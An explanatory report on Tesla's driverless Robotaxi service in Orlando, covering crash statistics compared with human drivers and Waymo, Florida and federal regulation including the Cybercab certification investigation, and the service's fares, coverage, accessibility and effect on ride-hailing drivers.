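The six driverless crashes in May and June all happened within those 380,000 miles, so Elluswamy's claim holds only if none of them counts as "notable". Most were trivial or somebody else's fault, so that description is reasonable. But it is unreasonable to then compare the resulting zero with a human benchmark that includes minor collisions, whoever caused them.

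#### The same test with later figures

Tesla's October figures are much stronger evidence, because they cover eight times the distance and use clearly defined outcomes.

| Outcome, if Tesla had none | Miles | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.1 million | 9 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 3.1 million | 4 | About 1 in 55 |
| Serious injury or death | 3.1 million | 0.65 | About 1 in 2 |
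| Serious injury or death | 10 million | 2.1 | About 1 in 8 |

The first two rows use Tesla's estimates for human drivers. The last two use Waymo's estimate of 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, which comes from the cities where Waymo operates. The 10-million-mile row is hypothetical, because Tesla's December announcement gave only the distance.

If the claim of no injuries is correct, luck is very unlikely to explain the record. Luck would still be unlikely if Tesla had left out one injury crash, because an average driver, who would be expected to have nine, would have about a 1 in 800 chance of having one or none. The result depends more on the benchmark. If human drivers on the same streets at the same hours would have had 4.5 injury crashes instead of nine, the chance of one or none rises to 6%.

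This is the best evidence so far that Tesla's driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do. It comes from Tesla, and the mileage may include some California driving with a person at the wheel, but it is much stronger than the evidence Tesla had when it launched the service in Orlando.

The record is too short to judge how often the worst crashes happen. Human drivers would have about a 50% chance of going 3.1 million miles without causing or suffering a serious injury. Tesla would need about 14 million miles without one to show, by the usual statistical standard, that its rate is lower than theirs. At its early December pace, it would reach that mileage before the end of the month.

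### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has enough mileage to measure serious injuries directly. For its 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2026, the company compares its crashes with what human drivers would have had:

- 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death;
- 82% fewer crashes with any injury;
- 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed;
- 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

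Waymo's researchers take human crash rates from police records in the cities where it operates. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, then adjust for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also assume the police never hear about 32% of them. They count crashes regardless of fault for both Waymo and human drivers.

The researchers published the method and a 2024 comparison based on 7.1 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo now applies the method to new data. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it lists the federal reports it used, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

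The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A self-driving car can avoid running a red light but has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind. Tesla's crash narratives also include many rear-end collisions.

Waymo's results show that a driverless car can be much safer than the average human driver, but they do not show that Tesla's is. Waymo's cars have different sensors, maps and software, and its remote staff do not drive them through traffic.

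Comparing the two companies' federal reports avoids most of the problems with human benchmarks, because both companies file under the same order. According to Alvarez, Waymo filed 46 monthly reports for June 2026 and 22 five-day reports in July. Lambert reported that Waymo drove 50.7 million miles from April to June, or about 17 million a month. Counting both sets of reports, that is about one report per 250,000 miles, or one per 370,000 if the five-day reports belong to a later period.

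Tesla's driverless cars crashed once every 83,000 miles, three to four times as often as Waymo's. The gap was smaller in September, when Tesla had about one crash per 167,000 miles. Some of the gap may come from differences in where the cars drive or how readily each company reports minor crashes. But it is too large to dismiss, and it weakens any suggestion that Tesla had matched Waymo by the time it came to Orlando.

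Injuries are harder to compare. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla would have had about two in the 3.1 million miles covered by its first safety report. At that rate, the chance of having none over that distance is about one in eight, so Tesla's cars could be as safe as Waymo's on this measure, or somewhat worse.

Even Waymo's figures do not cover Orlando. Its published mileage comes from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it had carried riders in Orlando for less than five months when the reporting period ended.

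## What Florida and federal rules require

To carry passengers without a driver in Orlando, Tesla needed cars that met federal vehicle standards, software that could obey traffic law, a way for the car to stop safely if the software failed, and at least $1 million of liability insurance. It did not need a permit from Florida or Orlando, and no official had to test the cars first.

Federal regulators can investigate a car and force a recall once it is on the road, but they do not approve it in advance. They also have no standard yet for how well driving software must perform. Tesla therefore decided for itself when its cars were ready for Orlando.

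### Florida's conditions

Florida first passed a law on self-driving cars in 2012 and gave it its current form in 2019. The main part is section 316.85 of the state's statutes, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (Florida Senate, 2024). A fully autonomous car may operate with or without a person inside, and Florida's traffic law treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged. The state's driver licensing rules do not apply to a car driving itself in this way (*Exemption*, Florida Senate, 2025).

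Tesla still had to meet several conditions:

- A self-driving car registered in Florida must have a label certifying that it meets federal safety standards, where federal law requires one. It must also be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws. Both rules are in section 319.145, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024).
- If the driving system fails, the car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state. The statute's example, in FindLaw's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), is a complete stop with the hazard lights on.
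- The car needs at least $1 million of liability cover for death, injury and property damage, plus personal injury and uninsured-driver cover. Public.Law's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* shows that either the car's owner or the ride network can buy the policy.
- The service must follow the state law for ride-hailing companies such as Uber, apart from any provisions that make sense only for a human driver.

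These sections don't require a company to prove to the state, before its first ride, that it meets the conditions. The safe-stop rule is the closest Florida comes to a safety requirement for the software, and it applies only when the system can no longer drive. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian while its software seems to be working normally could still satisfy that rule.

Florida also allows a remote operator to drive a car with nobody inside, so Tesla's practice of moving stuck cars remotely is legal there. But the licensing exemption covers cars driven by software, so a remote operator who takes the controls probably needs a driver's license.

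### Who is responsible after a crash?

Drivers in Florida normally have to stop after a crash, give their details and help anyone who is hurt. Under the 2019 act, the owner of a driverless car can meet these duties by having someone promptly contact the police, or by using a car that can alert the police itself.

The law is less clear about who is to blame for an injury. Section 316.85 makes the software the operator under the traffic chapter, but software cannot pay damages, and the section does not specify who should. An injured person might sue Tesla as the car's owner, because Florida courts have long held owners responsible when someone they allow to drive is careless. Or the person might argue that the software was a defective product, which usually requires expert evidence and access to the company's data.

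No Florida court had tested these arguments by the summer of 2026. In a law firm memo, *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, Smatko (2026) found no reported Florida decision on an injury involving a fully autonomous car. Under the insurance rule, money would probably be available for a victim, but the first serious case could take a long time to resolve.

### Changes since 2019

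The Florida legislature does not appear to have changed the main rules since 2019. In January 2026 a House member filed a bill to ban autonomous vehicles from certain activities unless a licensed human operator was aboard. It died in a subcommittee on March 13, according to LobbyTools (2026), which tracks Florida legislation.

The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 1220* (2026), a broader transportation bill, proposed criminal penalties for damaging autonomous vehicles or throwing things at them. The penalties would protect the cars but add no duties for the companies that run them. Turner's *Transportation bills roundup* (2026) reported that the session brought no major changes in transportation policy and that various proposals stalled.

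### Do regulations explain the slow rollout?

Texas and California both ask more of a company before it can carry paying passengers in a driverless car.

| | Florida | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approval before paid driverless rides | None | Authorization from the motor vehicle department | Permits from two agencies |
| What the company does first | Meets the legal conditions, without proving it | Makes written statements about its cars and gives emergency services a plan | Tests on public roads, starting with a person at the wheel |
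| Tesla's service in November 2026 | Driverless in three cities | Driverless in five cities | Drivers at the wheel |

Texas used to be about as permissive as Florida. Under a law passed in 2025, a company must state, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. The state can withdraw a company's authorization if its cars endanger the public. These rules are still much lighter than California's, because Texas relies on the company's statements and does not require a driving test.

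Florida sets no limit on the size of a fleet, and the law that allowed Tesla's Robotaxi service had been in force for seven years when the company opened there. Most of Tesla's Robotaxis were still in Texas, which suggests that regulation was not the main thing holding the company back.

Moravy's point about having to satisfy different local rules explains very little about Tesla's rollout within Florida, because state law forbids cities and counties from making such rules. State law would have allowed Tesla to open in Miami, Orlando and Tampa on the same day, or in all of Florida at once.

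California's regulations are the reason Tesla's Bay Area cars have drivers, though the company had barely started the testing it would need for a permit.

Musk may be right that regulators affect Tesla's pace, even though no rule in Florida was stopping the company from adding cars. He expects regulators to clamp down after a single injury, which is a good reason to keep the fleet small. A system without permits depends on this fear to make companies careful.

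### How federal certification works

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can check afterward, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. NHTSA does not inspect each new model before sale.

Tesla did not need a federal exemption to operate the Orlando Model Ys with an empty driver's seat, because they have the same steering wheel, pedals and mirrors as the cars it sells to the public.

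Passengers can learn little from the certification about how the car drives itself. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would provide strong enforcement "while we create performance requirements" (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Until those requirements exist, the agency relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. These can lead to changes in driving software, as Waymo's recall over flooded roads did, but only after something has gone wrong.

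### Is the Cybercab legal?

The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but the federal brake standard requires a foot control. Tesla could ask NHTSA for an exemption, wait for the agency to change the standard, or argue that the car already complies.

NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, on July 30, 2026. The exemption allowed Zoox to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels once it had state and local approval. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025.

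The standard may also change. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (Richman, 2026) covered the plan, but its headline makes the plan sound more final than it was. The rule was still a proposal when the Cybercab entered service in September. It was one of eight rule changes the agency had begun over the previous year, including others on windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors. NHTSA has said the existing standards apply until it finishes this work.

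Tesla did not request or wait for an exemption. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Moravy said on the July earnings call that the company was working with NHTSA to meet the federal standards. On September 3, Tesla began carrying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin and told the agency it had certified them as fully compliant. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles.

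Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, as every carmaker does with its cars (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The dispute is about whether Tesla had a valid basis for certifying a car without controls that the standards mention.

#### What NHTSA asked

On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which a company officer had to answer under oath. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes the main ones.

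NHTSA quoted the brake standard: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The agency told Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this provision unless the car has a foot-operated brake, and asked how the Cybercab complied without an exemption.

Tesla might have certified the car with temporary controls attached. Musk had said in July that the company was testing Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals to calibrate the chassis. But federal law prohibits a manufacturer from disabling required safety equipment, and NHTSA asked how removing the controls afterward would be legal. The agency did not accuse Tesla of doing this.

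Tesla might instead argue that some standards do not apply to a car that no person can drive. NHTSA is examining how much the certification relied on that argument, and it asked the company to list every requirement Tesla had treated as inapplicable and explain why. The agency also demanded any evidence that the Cybercab did not comply, including results from tests that Tesla considered invalid.

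The argument is hard to reconcile with the wording of the brake standard, although it makes some practical sense, because a brake pedal is useless if nobody is there to press it. It is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's decision to start changing the standard. The agency would have had much less reason to propose an exception for cars like the Cybercab if the standard already did not apply to them.

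Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla did respond, but the public cannot judge its answer. Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version contained one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

#### What it means for Orlando

The investigation does not affect the certification of the Model Ys that carry passengers in Orlando. It could limit Tesla's growth there, because the company has relied on Cybercabs for much of its recent expansion in Texas.

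Florida law requires a Cybercab registered in the state to have a valid federal certification where federal law requires one, so a federal ruling against Tesla could keep the car out of service in Florida too. This will matter first in Miami, the next city due to get the car.

Cybercabs have been driving around Orlando since at least June. *What is the Tesla Cybercab and what's it doing on Orlando's streets?* (Zizo, 2026) reported that a television photographer had seen one on Pine Hills Road. Federal law lets established carmakers test vehicles on public roads before certifying them, if they don't sell the test vehicles afterward. The Cybercab that Attractions Magazine photographed near Disney had Texas plates, and Florida's certification rule in section 319.145 applies only to vehicles registered in the state. So these tests do not show that either the federal or the state government has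 accepted the car for passenger service in Orlando.

### The school-zone complaint

NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition, which the agency received on September 23, links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened the review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition. Granting it would lead to a full investigation.

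The complaint covers both the Model Y and the Cybercab, so it is more relevant to Orlando's current service than the dispute over brake pedals. Three videos cannot show how often the cars speed, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. But if the problem is in software the whole fleet uses, it could affect Orlando even if all three videos come from elsewhere. School zones also test Tesla's approach well, because the car has to recognize that a lower limit applies only at certain times.

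The agency's investigation of FSD in poor visibility is further along, but it concerns customers' cars.

### The case for light rules

Supporters of light regulation say permits delay a technology that could prevent crashes. Morrison has said his agency wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to innovation" and keep the United States ahead in automated driving. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's record suggests, keeping them off the road leads to more injuries.

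In section 316.85, Florida's legislature stated that it intends to have uniform laws across the state. A trip across greater Orlando can pass through the city, unincorporated parts of Orange County and one or more smaller towns. If each local government could require its own permit or a person in the car, a short ride might become illegal partway through.

In Minneapolis, where the city has more freedom to regulate, the council approved a rule in October 2026 that would require a person in every autonomous vehicle, according to *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (Longworth, 2026). Mayor Jacob Frey said he was vetoing the rule because it did not make sense. The rule would remove much of the commercial reason for a robotaxi, since the company would still have to pay someone to sit in it.

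### The case against

Critics reply that officials should see evidence before the public takes the risk. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that Zoox had offered "lots of promises" and "no data" to show that its cars could operate safely. Zoox had submitted a petition that critics could examine, but Tesla did not have to submit anything similar before it opened in Orlando.

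Labor unions have led much of the opposition to self-driving cars elsewhere, partly because they fear that drivers will lose their jobs. Government Technology reports that opponents were trying to slow the rollout in Boston and San Diego, while Florida's legislators had already allowed the cars.

Florida's approach is easier to defend for Waymo than for Tesla. When each company opened in Orlando, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, while Tesla had driven about 380,000. Florida applied the same conditions to both, regardless of their driverless mileage.

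The lack of local data is also hard to defend. Sections 316.85, 319.145 and 627.749 do not require a company to report how many cars it runs in a city, how far they drive or how often they need remote help. Tesla's safety report includes some figures for individual cities, but Tesla chooses what to include. Florida could require monthly figures for each city without delaying any launches, so supporters of fast deployment would have little reason to object.

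### What can Orlando demand?

Florida bars local governments from imposing any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle rule "or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles or the people who operate them. Orlando and Orange County therefore cannot require permits or safety monitors, limit the number of Robotaxis, or make Tesla report its mileage.

The airport may charge Tesla reasonable fees, in line with what it charges similar companies, and decide where cars wait and pick up passengers. Tesla would therefore have to make arrangements with the airport before serving its terminals. There is no public sign that the airport has refused Tesla access.

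Police can enforce traffic law against a Robotaxi and investigate its crashes, but section 316.85 does not specify who should receive a ticket when the software is the operator. Firefighters need to know how to stop a driverless car, move it and reach the people inside. Florida's autonomous vehicle statutes do not require a company to teach them this before it starts service.

Waymo has offered this kind of help. In February 2026 it showed its cars to Tampa's fire and police departments and to Hillsborough County's fire service, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Tampa officials get firsthand look at Waymo vehicles ahead of launch*. It also developed an online course for emergency crews with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. Tesla has said it completes training for emergency crews before entering a market, but there appears to be no public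 account of what it offered in Orlando.

Orlando's mayor, Buddy Dyer, said he was "thrilled" that Waymo was coming to the city and hoped to be among its first riders there. After his ride, he called the trip smooth and was confident that the cars would carry residents safely, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo launches driverless ride service in Orlando*. Dyer does not appear to have made a similar statement about Tesla.

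## What the service offers Orlando's riders and means for its drivers

Tesla's launch changed very little for most people in Orlando. It gave people around Semoran Boulevard a cheap way to make short local trips, if a car was available. Visitors staying near the theme parks could not use it there, and Waymo already offered driverless rides across a much larger part of the city.

The launch probably had no noticeable effect on Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers either. In cities with large robotaxi fleets, drivers now complete somewhat fewer trips per hour, but there are no comparable figures for Orlando.

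### What a ride costs

At launch, a ride cost $3.25 plus about $1 a mile, according to FOX 35 Orlando and Greenberg. A five-mile trip cost about $8.25, with no driver to tip.

That formula may have been out of date even in July. Tesla introduced the same rates in Austin on March 7, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026). Within ten days it changed them to $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile, as The Driven's *Tesla lifts Robotaxi prices by up to 40 pct* (2026) reported. A five-mile ride would cost $10.00 at those rates. Either Tesla charged less in Orlando than in Austin, or local reporters repeated an old formula. Tesla does not appear to have announced a separate Orlando rate since, so the fare shown in the app is the only reliable guide.

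Low fares in Orlando may not last. Tesla charged a flat $4.20 when it started in Austin, and the price of a five-mile trip there more than doubled over the next nine months.

There is no published comparison of fares in Orlando. The best one comes from San Francisco, where Obi (2026), a service that compares ride prices, studied all four companies. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives the averages:

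| Service | Average San Francisco fare, January 2026 | Compared with Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 | |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 1.9 times |
| Uber | $17.47 | 2.1 times |
| Waymo | $19.69 | 2.4 times |

If the same ratios applied in Orlando, a five-mile trip that cost $8.25 with Tesla would cost about $16 with Lyft, $18 with Uber and $20 with Waymo. The real gap with Waymo is probably smaller, because Attractions Magazine found that Robotaxis in Orlando were only "a bit less expensive than Waymo" on average.

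Tesla's San Francisco cars had human drivers, so automation cannot explain their low fares. Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidizing the rides.

Uber and Lyft fares are also hard to predict. Consumer Reports found that both companies charge widely different prices for nearly identical rides, according to CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms*. A rider in Orlando would have to check all the apps at the same moment to know which was cheapest.

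Obi found no sign that Tesla raised its San Francisco fares when demand was high. This is good for riders who get a car, but higher fares discourage some people from booking and attract more drivers, so a company with fixed fares and a fixed number of cars will tend to have longer waits at busy times.

### Waits and rides in Orlando

The most useful first-hand account of Tesla's Orlando service is Attractions Magazine's video of its staff's first ride. The magazine's article does not give a waiting time or describe the route or drop-off. There appear to be no systematic figures for waiting times in the city.

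Robotaxi Tracker had found only two cars in Orlando by mid-August. When both were busy, new riders had to wait for one to finish its trip and drive over, or try again later.

Tesla's mileage suggests a fleet of up to about 20 cars by October, or one for every 1.3 to 2.3 square miles of the zone. That is close to the density in Austin during the autumn, so waits may have become reasonable at quiet times.

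Riders need a drop-off close to their destination as well as a short wait. In Dallas, one reporter spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes and ended up a 15-minute walk from the destination, according to Guessing Headlights' *Wait Times For Tesla Robotaxis Are Much Longer Than The Actual Rides*. A walk that long would be unpleasant in Orlando in July and impossible for some passengers.

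### Waymo's service

Waymo began carrying invited riders in Orlando on February 23, 2026, and opened to everyone on April 15. It started with a limited number of cars, concentrated along Interstate 4 and near the hotels on International Drive, according to Hoodline's *Waymo robotaxis quietly hit Orlando streets* (2026).

Waymo's Orlando service area covered 60 square miles in April, according to WKMG's *Waymo expands driverless ride hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). On October 27 Waymo added 53 square miles, bringing the total to 120, according to Attractions Magazine's *Waymo in Orlando expands to 120 square miles, adds more attractions* (2026). That total is roughly three to five times the area usually given for Tesla's zone.

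Waymo is also useful to residents. WFTV reported that its service area included Parramore, a neighborhood just west of downtown, and the residential areas of Richmond Heights and Williamsburg. In April its cars did not go east of Interstate 4 in downtown Orlando, according to Gotta Go Orlando. The October expansion added City Hall and the Dr. Phillips Center for the Performing Arts, both east of the interstate.

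Waymo's service area still has large gaps. Walt Disney World and the airport are outside it, although WDW News Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Arrive in Orlando* (2026) reported on launch day that the map included the airport and parts of Disney. Universal is inside the area, but Waymo does not pick up or drop off at CityWalk, its dining and entertainment district, or at Epic Universe, its newest park.

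At launch, Waymo's cars stayed off highways. A company representative told WFTV that Waymo wanted to master surface streets first and was working with the airport to gain access. Gotta Go Orlando reported that the cars were still not using Interstate 4 in April. Avoiding the interstate can make a trip between downtown and the tourist district much slower.

Waymo's cars have also made mistakes in Orlando. An editor at Attractions Magazine saw one waiting at a red light nearly two car lengths past the stop line. A social media post appeared to show another entering an intersection near Universal before the light turned green. These isolated sightings do not show how often such errors happen.

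Waymo has not said how many cars it runs in Orlando or how many people have used them. It opened in Dallas on the same day as in Orlando and carried nearly 150,000 riders there by early August, according to Waymo. Orlando's total could be quite different, because Orlando is a smaller city and its service opened to everyone almost four months before Dallas's.

### Which trips can each company serve?

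| Trip | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between two addresses near Semoran and Lee Vista | Yes | Depends on the addresses |
| International Drive hotel to SeaWorld | No | Yes |
| International Drive hotel to the Dr. Phillips Center | No | Yes, since October |
| Hotel to Epic Universe | No | No drop-off at the park |
| Hotel to Walt Disney World | No | No |
| Airport terminal to any hotel | No | No |

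Neither company serves some of the most important trips for visitors. A family on vacation typically goes from the airport to a hotel, between the hotel and the parks, and back to the airport. Tesla cannot provide any of those rides, so the family still needs a rental car, a shuttle or a human driver.

The travel blog Your Mileage May Vary made a similar point about Waymo in *Waymo Is Live in Orlando*. It called the city a "tourism machine" and said the service would remain an "interesting new option" until it included the airport and freeways. This applies even more to Tesla, whose zone also leaves out International Drive.

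The lack of service to the airport terminals also affects residents. The airport is a major employer just south of Tesla's zone, but workers who live in the zone cannot take a Robotaxi to the terminal. The service is better suited to shopping trips, visits to friends, and dinner outings from nearby hotels.

Tesla may have started in a small area of ordinary streets because it is an easier place to test a new service. Terminals have crowded curbs and their own pickup rules, and the resorts are private property with complicated entrances. But the small area gives Tesla little experience with the trips that would make Robotaxi valuable in Orlando.

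### Who can use a Robotaxi?

#### Wheelchair users

A standard Model Y has no ramp or lift, so people who must stay in their wheelchair while traveling cannot use it. Someone who can move into a regular seat may be able to ride, but the car has no driver to fold the wheelchair and put it in the trunk. Tesla does not appear to have announced any wheelchair-accessible cars for Orlando.

When a company removes the driver, passengers lose help with boarding, among other things. Leah Kaplan, who worked on a George Washington University study of the subject, said it is easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before" (GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025)).

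#### People who cannot drive

Driverless cars can give more independence to people who cannot drive but can get into an ordinary car. The National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo's Houston service partly because the cars accept guide dogs. The Epilepsy Foundation Texas supported the Dallas service because some medical conditions prevent people from driving. The benefit is real, although both statements come from announcements by Waymo, which naturally chose favorable ones.

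In Orlando, Waymo partnered with Lighthouse Central Florida, which helps people with vision loss. By late October it was unclear whether the partnership was still active, and Attractions Magazine had asked Waymo about it.

Tesla also accepts service animals. But it tells riders to match the car's license plate with the one in the app, which a blind person traveling alone may be unable to do. A human driver can call out the passenger's name.

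#### Families

Tesla's minimum age of 8 rules out many of the families who visit Orlando. Each car carries at most three passengers, so two parents with two children 8 or older would need two cars, with an adult in each.

Teenagers cannot ride alone either. Waymo lets those aged 13 to 17 do so in Phoenix and Nashville, through an account linked to a parent's, but had not announced this for Orlando by late September.

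#### People without smartphones

Because the person who books must also ride, someone without a smartphone can use Robotaxi only with a companion who has one.

These riders could also lose out if robotaxis draw passengers away from buses. Greenberg noted that critics have said Waymo could undermine public transit. Waymo has responded with a rewards program for people who combine its rides with transit, but the program is starting in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla's small Orlando fleet is unlikely to have affected bus ridership.

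### What has happened to drivers in other cities?

There is no reliable public count of ride-hailing and taxi drivers in greater Orlando. Many people drive part-time or drive for both Uber and Lyft, so adding up the companies' totals would count some of them twice.

Other cities have had robotaxis for longer and in much larger numbers. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported in August that robotaxis accounted for 15% of the money spent on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to estimates from the research firm YipitData.

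The most detailed evidence on drivers comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks their earnings. Gridwise Analytics (2026) compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the country as a whole. Trips per hour fell by 5.32% in those five cities and by 2.56% nationwide. According to Quartz's *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy*, the five-city decline occurred between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025.

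The extra decline in the robotaxi cities was 2.76 percentage points. For a driver who used to complete two trips an hour, that means one fewer trip every 18 hours, or about two fewer in a 40-hour week. The loss is modest, but it matters to a driver who depends on the income and still has to pay for the car.

Gridwise's comparison does not prove that robotaxis caused the extra decline. The five cities differ from the rest of the country in other ways, and the number of drivers may have grown faster there. Gridwise acknowledges in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other market changes.

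Trips per hour can also understate the harm to drivers. If robotaxis take a tenth of the trips and a tenth of the drivers quit, those who remain will be as busy as before, but drivers' total hours and earnings will have fallen. In Los Angeles, drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also relies on Gridwise data. Some of those drivers may have chosen to work less, but others probably found that the extra hours no longer paid enough.

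#### Are Uber and Lyft cushioning the effect?

Uber and Lyft seem to be absorbing some of the pressure themselves. Over two years, their platform fee rate fell 17.6% in the robotaxi cities, while it rose 6.9% nationwide. In San Francisco, it fell 46%. Bonus pay per trip rose 186% in the robotaxi cities, compared with 41% nationwide.

These figures from Gridwise are consistent with Uber and Lyft having to compete harder for passengers who could take a robotaxi and for drivers who might leave. The increase in bonuses may sound enormous only because they were small to begin with. Drivers also cannot rely on bonuses as they can on regular fares, because the companies can withdraw them.

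#### Do robotaxis take trips from drivers or create new ones?

YipitData found some evidence that many robotaxi trips are new. It used emailed receipts to compare 268 established Uber riders who had started using Waymo with 9,493 in the same cities who never had. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, but the Waymo users' total rideshare trips rose by 11.0%, according to *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026).

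If Waymo had mainly replaced Uber, Waymo users' Uber trips should have fallen much faster than everyone else's. But people may have tried Waymo because they were starting to travel more, perhaps after moving or changing jobs. Without Waymo, they might have taken those extra trips with Uber. The group was also small, and YipitData describes its members as unusually heavy early users.

Robotaxis probably take some work from drivers, but less than their market share suggests. Human drivers also have advantages that may last for some time. University of Maryland researchers found that companies like Uber and Lyft remain more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators (Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026)). One likely reason is that drivers bring their own cars and can work when demand is high, while a robotaxi company has to pay for its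 cars even when they are idle. This would especially help in Orlando, where thousands of people may leave a theme park at about the same time.

### The likely effect in Orlando

Tesla's fleet is too small to have had a measurable effect on Orlando's drivers. If it had 20 cars in October, each driving 177 miles a day with passengers aboard for two-thirds of that distance, it would have provided about 470 five-mile rides a day. A driver who completes two trips an hour provides 16 in an eight-hour shift, so Tesla would have been doing the work of about 30 full-time drivers. On the same assumptions, the two cars seen in August would have done the work of three drivers.

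The loss to drivers is even smaller if some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Ordinary weekly changes in tourism would hide an effect this small.

Waymo is more likely than Tesla to affect Orlando's drivers first. KQED (2025) reported that Waymo had over 600 vehicles in about 120 square miles of Los Angeles by October 2025. Waymo's Orlando zone is now the same size, so with a similar density of cars, its fleet there would be about 30 times as large as Tesla's.

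For now, only human drivers make the airport and Disney trips. But if robotaxis take many of the short rides on International Drive, more drivers may wait for passengers at the airport, and each would get fewer trips there. If Waymo or Tesla then gained access to the airport, much more of the drivers' income would be at risk.

### Will robotaxis create new jobs?

The job losses that unions fear would hit full-time drivers hardest. KQED's report featured Oscar Cordero, who was waiting for customers at Los Angeles International Airport and had worked full-time for Uber and Lyft for nine years.

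The industry usually answers that robotaxis need workers too. People have to clean, charge and repair the cars, and others help passengers or guide a stuck car remotely. These jobs may suit some drivers better, especially if they come with regular hours and a fixed wage.

Robotaxis will almost certainly provide fewer jobs per ride than cars with human drivers, because a robotaxi company saves money by using less labor. If one worker could clean and charge ten cars during a shift, a fleet of 20 would need two people on duty. Providing the same rides with human drivers would take about 30 of them. The one-to-ten ratio is only an illustration, and Tesla has not published staffing figures for Orlando.

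Lower fares could narrow the difference by leading people to take more rides, but not all of the new work would be in Orlando. Cleaning and charging have to happen near the cars, while Tesla's remote operators work in Texas and California.
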